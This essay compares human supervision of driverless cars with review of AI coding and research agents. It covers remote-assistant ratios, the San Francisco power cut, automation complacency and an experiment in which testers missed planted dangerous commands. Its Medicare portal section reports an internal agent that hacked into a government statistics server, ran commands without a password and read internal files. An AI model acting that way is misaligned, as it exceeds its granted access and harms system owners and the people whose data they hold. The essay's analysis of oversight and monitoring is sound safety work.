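The DMV's order applies to Waymo's permits for driverless testing and deployment, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). California issues a separate permit for testing with a safety driver, so Waymo can presumably put people back at the wheel to collect the evidence it needs. Its driverless cars still give more than half a million rides a week on other streets. A company can therefore need safety drivers on some roads while running much the same software without them elsewhere.

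It would be natural to set the level of review for AI agents by operating domain too. A company might let an agent update documentation unattended, review its changes to ordinary features, and require two people to approve anything that handles payments. Review would then have no single end date, and a forecast of "a decade" could be right for payments and far too long for documentation. After a bad failure, a company might also restore review for one kind of task and leave the rest unchanged, much as Waymo stopped freeway rides in May.

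The Cruise and Waymo cases count against the assumption in the slow and fast forecasts that reviewers won't return once they are removed. They only partly support the changed-role forecast. Both companies lost permission because their software failed, so neither case shows that people would still be needed if the software were good enough.

Restoring review can also be harder than removing it. Tesla's Cybercab has no controls for a safety driver to use, so if the software proves unsafe, Tesla will have to restrict where the cars go or take them off the road. A company could have similar trouble restoring review of AI agents if it has dismissed its reviewers or if its programmers no longer understand the code the agents have written.

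Car companies also operate in public and under permits. Police officers and construction workers can see a Waymo car in the wrong place, and Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a clip of the car at the police traffic break went viral. The DMV could then impose a restriction within a week. Few AI agents need a comparable permit, and many of their mistakes go unnoticed in a file or database. The company that saved money by ending review will usually decide whether to restore it, and may be slow to learn that anything has gone wrong.

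## How many remote assistants the cars still need

The forecast that the human role will change depends heavily on how many people a company still needs to help its driverless cars. A company saves little labour if it needs one assistant for every two cars, and it has almost stopped supervising them if it needs only one for every thousand.

### How Waymo and Tesla handle a request

Waymo gave its fullest account of remote assistance in its February 2026 letter to Senator Markey. The car's software sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation in which more context might help. It may do so even when its confidence is high enough to continue without help. Waymo then matches the request with an available assistant who has passed a test for that type of question. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle.

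The car can keep driving while it waits for an answer, which takes seconds on average. In the vast majority of cases, the software resolves its own question before the answer comes. If advice does arrive, the software can follow it, delay acting on it or reject it. In a video Waymo published, the car delays taking a suggested route because it has detected a cyclist who will soon be in the way. After handling a request, the assistant returns to a general pool and takes the next one from any car.

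Tesla's operators also wait for requests, but they have more power over the car. Besides driving it slowly as a last resort, they can nudge it a short distance, reboot its systems or change its destination. This matters for staffing because a Waymo assistant is usually free again within seconds, whereas a remote driver can't help another car until the first is out of trouble. Tesla didn't tell the senator how many operators it has or how often they drive the cars.

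### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

The figures that Waymo published on the day it sent the letter allow a rough calculation:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per assistant on duty | 3,000 ÷ 70 | about 43 |
| Assistant-hours per week | 70 × 168 | 11,760 |
| Miles per assistant-hour | 4 million ÷ 11,760 | about 340 |
| Rides per assistant-hour | 400,000 ÷ 11,760 | about 34 |

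Understanding AI, in an extract republished by Human Progress, called 70 remote assistants a surprisingly small number with big implications for Waymo's commercial viability. The number also limits how much help the cars can be getting, because even if the assistants were never idle, they could average only 106 seconds per ride.

The supervision ratio of 43 overstates how many moving cars each assistant covers, because it includes cars that are parked or charging. If Waymo's cars average 15 mph in city traffic (an assumption, since Waymo doesn't publish the figure), 340 miles is about 23 hours of driving, so each assistant on duty would cover about 23 moving cars.

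Waymo needs to employ more assistants than the ratio suggests, because the ratio counts only those on duty. May Mobility's assistants work just under seven hours per shift, excluding breaks. If Waymo's assistants worked five such shifts a week, it would need about 340 people to keep 70 on duty around the clock, or one for every nine cars.

Remote assistants are also only a small part of the staff who support the fleet. Others clean, repair, charge and retrieve the cars. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Leah Kaplan, Lola Nurullaeva and John Paul Helveston, who modelled the replacement of ordinary taxis with robotaxis and estimated that it would eliminate 57–76% of frontline jobs. That would leave 24–43 of every 100 jobs, far more than the ratio of one assistant for every 43 cars suggests.

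The February figures appear to be the latest on staffing. Waymo operated in 13 metropolitan areas by September, but Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, notes that the company was not disclosing exact fleet sizes. Waymo's May recall covered 3,871 vehicles. With 70 assistants, that would be about 55 vehicles per assistant, but Waymo may have hired more people as the fleet grew.

Remote assistance may already be cheap enough that Waymo has little reason to eliminate it. If an assistant cost $34 an hour, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, assistance would add $1 to the cost of each ride. Doubling the number of cars per assistant would save 50 cents a ride. In the 2024 cost model, competitiveness depended most on how heavily a company used its cars. This supports the forecast that the role will change, since a company can make its service profitable while keeping some people on call.

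### Cruise and the Chinese rule

Cruise was more open about its staffing, but only after the collision in October 2023 put it under scrutiny. According to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said people interacted with the cars roughly 4% of the time. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* presents the frequency of remote assistance as evidence that the cars were not really driving themselves.

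The Cruise figures are consistent with each other. If each of an assistant's 15 cars needs help 4% of the time, the assistant is busy 60% of the time. With 20 cars, the figure is 80%. At 12 mph, a car that needs help every four to five miles makes 2.4 to 3 requests an hour, so for help to take up 4% of its time, each session would last a little under a minute.

Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant in 2026 is two to three times Cruise's ratio in 2023, a gain of less than half a nine (a full nine is a tenfold improvement). This may overstate the difference. If each Waymo assistant covers 23 moving cars, the cars could be getting help for up to 4.4% of their driving time, slightly more than Cruise reported. If Waymo's assistants are as busy as Cruise's seem to have been, the share is between 2.6% and 3.5%. Waymo's cars may need far less help than that, but its staffing figures are not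 enough to establish that.

Brad Ideas' *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues that a few requests for help an hour had nothing to do with safety and didn't hurt Cruise's commercial prospects. The staffing figures support the commercial claim, because one assistant for 15 cars already removes most of the labour of driving. But a request can still concern safety, as when a Waymo passed a stopped school bus on an assistant's bad advice.

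In China, the ratio has partly depended on regulation. Regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, because they worried about traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. They have since loosened the requirement. While such a rule is in force, a company's staffing is weak evidence of how much help its cars need. With one assistant for every three cars, Cruise's assistants would have been busy only 12% of the time. A sudden improvement in the ratios of Chinese companies such as Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide could therefore come from a change in the rules.

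### Calculating the supervision ratio

The number of cars that one assistant can support depends on how often the cars ask for help, how long each request takes and how busy the company is willing to keep its staff. If a car makes 0.5 requests an hour and each takes two minutes, it needs one minute of help for every hour of driving. An assistant who is busy 70% of the time provides 42 minutes of help an hour, enough for 42 cars. In general:

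vehicles per assistant = target share of time busy ÷ (requests per vehicle-hour × hours per request)

Very different cars can produce the same ratio:

| Requests per vehicle-hour | Time per request | Help needed per vehicle-hour | Vehicles per assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 seconds | 1 minute | 42 |
| 0.5 | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 42 |
| 0.1 | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 42 |
| 0.05 | 2 minutes | 6 seconds | 420 |

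All four rows assume that assistants are busy 70% of the time. The car in the first row requests help 30 times as often as the car in the third, but a company would need the same number of assistants for either. The fourth row shows the car from the second row with one more nine, which here means that it requests help a tenth as often, so each assistant can support ten times as many cars.

In practice, the gain might be smaller, because the requests that disappear first may be the easy ones. About 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 helped cars past unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 6%, which the company attributed to better lane changing and avoidance. If the remaining requests are harder and take twice as long, a tenfold drop in requests lets each assistant handle only five times as many cars.

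The target has to be well below 100% because requests arrive at random. If a lone assistant were busy 70% of the time, about seven in ten cars would have to wait. In a pool of 70 equally busy assistants, a standard queueing formula predicts that only about one request in 300 would have to wait, because someone is almost always free. This is a good reason for Waymo to use a general pool. But its assistants can take only the types of request they have passed tests for, so the pool is really several smaller ones, and waits are probably longer than the formula predicts.

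### The San Francisco power cut

The queueing calculation assumes that cars ask for help independently. Suppose that 70 assistants support 2,940 cars, and each car normally needs one minute of help an hour, which takes up 70% of the assistants' time. Then the traffic lights fail in one city, and 829 of the cars, fewer than a third, each make ten requests an hour that take 20 seconds to answer. Those cars now need about 46 assistants, and the rest of the fleet still needs 35. The total of 81 is more than the 70 available, so the queue keeps growing, and after an hour a new request waits about ten minutes.

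On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's remote assistants fell behind on requests from its cars. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, some lights were out from about noon, and the cars handled them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

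Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, though not all at once. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, a total that Waymo said includes ordinary traffic delays. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and workers had to retrieve the car in the rest, up to 64 cases. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections successfully, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

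A remote assistant's late answer is normally harmless if the car has stopped safely, but not if it has stopped in an intersection. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a stationary Waymo that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks it missed many more.

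Waymo blamed the same surge for slow answers on its hotline, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s summary of a later city hearing. So when the city most needed someone to order a blocked street cleared, the people who could do it were hardest to reach.

Requests may also take longer to resolve in a crisis. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if assistants deal with each car separately. The number of requests and the time per request in the formula then rise together.

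Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That seems fair, because the software could handle a dark traffic light. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet had only a few hundred cars. They had worked in smaller power cuts but became a serious problem in a larger fleet.

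Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests, and can now tell its cars that an area has lost power so that they ask less often. At the hearing, the company also said it could bring in more assistants as demand rose, but would not say how many it had added (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*). Zoox can cut demand more directly, by monitoring how busy its assistants are and taking robotaxis out of service if the assistants can't keep up.

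Relying on extra staff alone would be expensive, because most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. A driverless car company must therefore either pay for idle assistants or accept that it may sometimes have to shut down part of its service.

### Hidden dependence or steady progress

Senator Edward J. Markey's investigation asked seven companies how often their cars receive help per mile or per trip, and how often the help changes what the car does. All seven withheld the answers, which would have settled much of the uncertainty about the ratio. His office concluded that the companies were hiding their cars' true level of autonomy. In its view, cars that often need advice still depend heavily on people, even if nobody drives them remotely.

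Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its cars' performance, because the software resolves most of them itself. It said improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it expected the decline to continue. It did not give the figures, which it regards as trade secrets.

Both descriptions could be accurate. A car might request help every few miles and still do so half as often as it did two years ago. The senator is concerned about how often the cars need help now, so Waymo's claim that the rate is falling would not answer that concern.

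A car designed to pull over when it loses contact with an assistant can avoid a crash without one, and may need a person only to finish its trip. This weakens the senator's case on safety, since his office argues that such cars must rely on timely advice. Waymo's case is weaker for requests that stop the car, because the software does not always resolve the question alone. Eighteen days before the letter, the company had told the state commission that its cars wait at some dark traffic lights until an assistant answers.

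The dispute would be easier to resolve if precautionary requests, which a car sends while it drives on, were separated from requests that keep it standing in the road. The second kind shows that the car can't yet do without a person. California already requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without help, but companies say the reports are confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo first refused to give the number of stops during the power cut, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the total three weeks later, but not the duration or location of each stop, which San Francisco wants for its emergency planning. Waymo also says that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car really needed help.

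The investigation focused heavily on the connection delay between car and assistant. Among the companies that reported a figure, the typical one-way delay ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's delay was longer to the Philippines, where about half of its assistants work, than to its American centres. Such delays matter greatly for remote driving, but much less for advice to a stationary car. In the power cut, the delays that caused trouble lasted minutes because too few assistants were free.

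May Mobility gave a better reason for secrecy than competition. It said that companies have no standard way to count requests for help, so comparing their figures could mislead people. California's disengagement reports had the same problem. As with those reports, publishing request rates could also tempt companies to make their cars request help less often. Waymo's changes after the power cut, which make its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", will lower its request rate, but they will improve safety only if the cars' own decisions are good enough.

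This is also why a high ratio of cars to assistants is only indirect evidence of reliability. Assistants hear about situations that the car's software flags as uncertain. If the software misidentifies a closed lane as open, the car may drive in without requesting help, so the mistake doesn't add to the assistants' workload. A fleet that often made such mistakes could have a high ratio and a poor safety record. Waymo's ratio is reassuring mainly because its crash record on city streets is also good.

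### Measuring the ratio for AI agents

A company that runs AI agents could calculate a comparable ratio by logging how many hours its agents run, how often they stop to ask a person a question, and how long each answer takes, including the time the person spends working out what the agent was doing. A remote assistant can often understand a driving scene quickly from the camera feeds, but a programmer may have to read several files before answering a question about one line of code.

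Review of finished work needs a separate entry, because Waymo's 70 assistants do nothing equivalent. Suppose an agent asks a question every two hours and each answer takes ten minutes, so it needs five minutes of help per hour. It also finishes one task an hour, and a person takes 15 minutes to review the result. If staff are busy 70% of the time, the ratios are:

| What people do | Human time per agent-hour | Agents per person |
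|---|---|---|
| Answer questions only | 5 minutes | 8.4 |
| Answer questions and review a tenth of the tasks | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 |
| Answer questions and review every task | 20 minutes | 2.1 |

Only the first row is comparable with Waymo's 43. In this example, reviewing a 10% sample instead of all the work triples the number of agents per person, even though the agents are the same. A company that reported this increase as a sign of greater reliability would mislead its customers unless it also showed that the unreviewed work was as good as the reviewed work.

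Agents often work several times faster than people, so an hour of an agent's time may replace most of a working day. If so, the two-to-one ratio in the last row greatly understates the labour those agents save. Human minutes per completed task would be a fairer measure, as rides per assistant-hour is for Waymo.

The company should also record when the questions arrive. If a login service fails or a supplier changes its website, thousands of agents might ask for help within minutes, as Waymo's cars did at the dark traffic lights. An average over a quiet month would not show this risk. Unlike Waymo, which could hardly switch off a city's traffic lights as an experiment, the company could test for it by cutting off a shared service in a trial and counting the requests.

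None of these records would show how often an agent should have asked for help but didn't. To find out, the company would have to check a sample of tasks in which the agent never asked for help, using reviewers who are good at spotting mistakes the agent missed.

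## Whether human supervisors catch rare failures

The slow forecast depends on reviewers making agents' work safer until the agents are reliable enough to work without review. Reviewers can do this only if they notice the remaining failures, and people tend to get worse at noticing failures as they become rarer.

### Why attention falls

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits automate whatever they can. They leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and both jobs are harder than they look.

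Bainbridge cited vigilance studies, which test how long people can watch for rare events. Even highly motivated people could stay attentive for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happened. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

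Taking over from automation is hard because skills fade without practice, and an emergency demands more skill than normal running. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing, and those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to find out. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years as manual operators, which their successors would never learn. Programmers who review agents' code today also learned by writing code themselves. Strauch, in a later paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, credits her with predicting problems that later caused accidents.

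In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reviewed research on how well people monitor automation. It concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they are less likely to detect one when the system seldom fails. The NTSB calls this automation complacency.

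A supervisor may have little to do, judging by Waymo's disengagement record. In 2020 its test cars drove 29,945 miles per reported disengagement. At an average of 30 mph, a safety driver who spent four hours of each shift at the wheel would go about 250 shifts, or roughly a working year, between disengagements.

### Google's commuters

Google saw complacency among its own staff. In autumn 2012, it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers promised in writing to pay attention all the time and knew a camera was filming them. One volunteer still turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop and charge a phone.

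John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, showed reporters videos from 2013 of employees napping, putting on makeup and using their phones behind the wheel at up to 56 mph. He said drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". A couple of days after the napping incident, the company gave up on features that needed a driver to take over, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017).

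Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but other researchers' results were discouraging. One study found that drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and in another some took up to 17 seconds. In a speech quoted in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, the company attributed the problem to people trusting driver assistance too much as it improves.

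Waymo has not said how many volunteers stopped paying attention, and the story makes its strategy look better than that of competitors who sell driver assistance. Google also wanted cars that could carry people who can't drive. The volunteers were ordinary commuters, so the trial doesn't show how trained safety drivers would behave, and Google and Waymo continued to employ safety drivers for years.

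### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The safety driver was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

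This driver had completed a three-week training course and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier. On the night of the crash, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She still took control within three seconds when the automated system warned her, about 19 minutes before the crash, that it was disengaging, but she missed the later failure, which came without a warning.

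The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Uber had cameras pointed at its safety drivers but rarely watched the recordings. When it did, it found 18 drivers who had broken its phone rule in less than a year. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever checked this driver's recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

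Having a safety driver also influenced the software's design. When the software detected an emergency that required very hard braking, it delayed braking for one second, partly so that the driver could take over. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. A supervisor can therefore make a system less safe if engineers rely on that person and leave out automatic protection.

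### The school bus in Austin

A remote assistant does not have to stay alert for hours, because the car sends a request when it needs help, but the assistant can still answer wrongly. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not yet give a probable cause.

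The car had correctly stopped before human advice led it to pass the bus illegally. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that every company it questioned had said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus, so drivers at the scene did no better.

Waymo's software has also made errors around school buses, and bad advice did not cause all of them. In December 2025 the company recalled its cars to fix a defect that could make them pass a stopped bus after first slowing or stopping. On 9 November 2026, federal regulators began reviewing whether the fix had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the new software was on every affected car.

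In this case, a wrong no could have put a child in danger, which is worse than the delay to an empty car that a wrong yes would have caused. Waymo could require two assistants to answer no before a car passes a possible school bus. If each wrongly answered no once in 100 times, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so once in 10,000 times. The real gain would be smaller, because a poor camera view could mislead both.

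### Approving an agent's steps

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for permission before each action, such as running a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. People seem to take more care over a few substantial decisions than over dozens of small ones, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

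Anthropic tested whether human supervisors catch rare failures with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving the request did no harm.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The drop fits the vigilance research, though testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth request.

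The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so programmers working on their own systems might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agent run longer without interruption. Its data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap. The harm was also graded by an AI model.

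The experiment also shows that people would add little to the automatic check. The check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and testers stopped six of them, or about 5%. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have stopped about 16.

Users had already reduced their own role by starting a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Agents still made dangerous mistakes, but a machine caught more of them than people did, so approving every step stopped being the default for users on those plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be sensible if such requests are rare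 enough for users to read each one, but the experiment did not test it.

### Watching and interrupting

Users who stop approving each step can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work).

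Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with experienced users approving less but watching actively and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't measure how many failures people missed. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Sarkar, who found that experienced developers were more likely to accept agent-written code, which could reflect good judgement or misplaced trust.

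A supervisor who watches an agent may interrupt it too late, whereas approval comes before the action. Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents its customers had built, and judged only 0.8% irreversible. If these were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, and a company could require approval only for that work.

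People were also less involved in harder work. They had some form of involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where approving every step takes too long. Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none, so the true shares may be lower.

### The cost of each failure caught

Suppose agents fail on 1 task in 1,000 and reviewers catch 60% of the failures. Out of 100,000 tasks, 100 fail. The reviewers catch 60 and miss 40, and they do 1,667 reviews for each failure they catch. If a review takes 15 minutes and a reviewer costs $60 an hour, each catch takes about 417 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, and costs $25,000.

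The cost rises tenfold with every nine the agent gains, even if reviewers stay as alert as before:

| Agent's failure rate | Reviews per catch if reviewers catch 60% | Cost per catch | Reviews per catch if they catch 13.6% | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 17 | $250 | 74 | $1,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 167 | $2,500 | 735 | $11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,667 | $25,000 | 7,353 | $110,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,667 | $250,000 | 73,529 | $1.1 million |

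The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, which take seconds to answer. Someone who spends 15 minutes reviewing finished work should catch more, so the last two columns are a pessimistic case. But if reviewers pay less attention as failures become rarer, they will also catch a smaller share of them, which moves a company both down and to the right in the table.

Human review also adds less reliability than its cost might suggest. Catching 60% of failures cuts the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500, a gain of 0.4 nines, where each nine is a tenfold reduction in failures. Catching 13.6% adds 0.06 nines, while an automatic check that catches 89% adds almost a full nine.

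Reviewers also reject some good work. If they wrongly reject 1% of it, they will raise 999 false alarms over the 100,000 tasks, along with 60 real catches. Only about one rejection in 18 would be right, which gives people a reason to take rejections less seriously.

### Practice, planted errors and requests for help

Supervisors may miss failures because companies design their jobs badly. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and reports the lapse to a supervisor. These measures would probably have interrupted the Tempe driver's television show. They can keep a driver's eyes on the road, but they can't ensure that the driver understands what is happening there, and a second person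 doubles the labour in each car.

Regular practice helps human supervisors take over from automation. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she thought training should teach general strategies. A software company could likewise have its reviewers write some code themselves, though this would use up some of the time that agents save.

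A company could plant known errors to keep reviewers attentive. If it added 20 to every 1,000 results, reviewers would see an error about once in 49 results instead of once in 1,000, with only 2% more results to check. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In a study she cites, operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer only added to their work. A company can avoid some of this distrust by telling reviewers afterwards which errors it planted. Before the work takes effect, it also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed. Reviewers might still learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

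Even so, planted errors are useful for measuring the catch rate. With 100 of them, a company could estimate a catch rate of around 60% to within about ten percentage points. At the rate in the example, planting 100 errors would take 5,000 results. Waiting for 100 real failures would take 100,000, and the company still wouldn't know about the ones everyone missed.

Measuring performance on planted errors would miss some of what people contribute. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating variation in human performance only as a source of error, and argues that the usual safety measures depend on people's ability to adapt. For example, a reviewer might notice that an agent has solved the wrong problem, even though nobody had thought to plant that kind of error.

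Supervisors use their attention better when they respond to requests from the system than when they watch it constantly. The Tempe driver responded to an alert within seconds, and Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments, and the Austin assistant answered a well-timed question incorrectly. Requests therefore work best alongside automatic checks and occasional audits of tasks where the agent asked no questions.

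### When review stops being worth its cost

Review pays for itself only while the harm it prevents is worth more than the reviewer's time:

failure rate × share of failures caught × harm per failure > cost of one review

At $15 a review, the point at which a company should stop depends mostly on the harm:

| Harm per failure | Stop when failures are rarer than, if reviewers catch 60% | Stop when failures are rarer than, if they catch 13.6% |
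|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 4 | Review never pays |
| $10,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 91 |
| $10 million | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 91,000 |

In the middle row, review stops saving money once an agent is 99.75% reliable, well short of the five nines in Karpathy's account. At that level, the agent would fail 25 times in every 10,000 tasks. Review would prevent 15 of those failures, but reviewing all 10,000 tasks would cost as much as those 15 would. For work that could do $10 million of damage, review stays worthwhile for at least two more nines of reliability.

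When a company has a good automatic check, human testing stops being worth its cost sooner. In Anthropic's experiment, testers on their own stopped 143 dangerous commands, but the check would have missed only six of those. A company that already used the check would therefore pay about 24 times as much for each additional catch as a company without it, and might do better to spend the money on a second, different check.

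The calculation leaves out some benefits of review, such as keeping programmers familiar enough with the code to repair it in an emergency. It also depends on whose losses the company counts. If an agent's mistake leaks customers' data and the customers bear most of the harm, review will become unprofitable for the company long before it stops being worthwhile for everyone affected. Legal liability can give the company more financial reason to keep reviewing by making it pay for more of the damage.

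## Which agent tasks resemble driving

Whether human review is worthwhile depends heavily on how much harm a failure can do, and that varies far more among agents' tasks than among car journeys. The comparison with self-driving cars may therefore hold for only some tasks. The comparison also depends on whether people can catch or undo a mistake, whether the agent can stop safely and asks for help when it needs it, whether copies of the agent fail at the same time, whether anyone wants the agent to fail, and who is liable.

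### Undoing and checking mistakes

A single driving mistake can kill someone. A few agents could also make a fatal mistake, such as prescribing a dangerous dose of a drug, but a faulty draft of a program usually wastes a few hours of a programmer's time.

People can often undo a change to a file, but not a collision. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. If the agent moves a picture to the Trash, the user has 30 days to get it back, but if it deletes the picture permanently, the user can't recover it. The Trash helps only if the user notices the mistake within 30 days, so noticing quickly matters as much as having a way to recover the file.

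Some agent tasks resemble driving because people can't check each action before it takes effect, as they can with a code change. In a live chat, for example, the customer reads the agent's answer before anyone else can check it. A car in traffic can't wait for a check, but a company can sometimes create time for one, for instance by holding refunds overnight before it pays them.

### The Medicare portal

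A task's description can be a poor guide to the harm an agent might do. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent ran instructions on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

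The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, on 10 September, and staff there saw the email the next day, 12 weeks after the breach. By contrast, the California DMV acted within a week of Waymo's mistakes on the freeways.

An agent's access is a better guide to how much review it needs than the type of task it does. A company that went by task type would probably have let the agent that broke into the portal work unattended, since research sounds harmless. Without an internet connection, that agent could not have broken in. The number of runs matters too, because even an agent that succeeds 99.9999999% of the time would fail a few times in a few billion runs.

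### Safe stops for agents

Pulling over works for a car because it removes most of the danger. A parked car can't run into anyone, and it can usually stay at the roadside for an hour without making matters worse. Exceptions include the Waymos that waited in intersections during the San Francisco power cut and the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

An agent that halts may leave the system it was changing in a state nobody planned for. Suppose a shop stores each customer's address as one line of text, and an agent is moving the addresses to a new table with separate fields for street, city and postcode. It copies each address and then deletes the original. If it halts halfway, the shop's old and new software can each find only half the addresses. The shop can't send out all its orders with either, and the backlog grows as more orders arrive.

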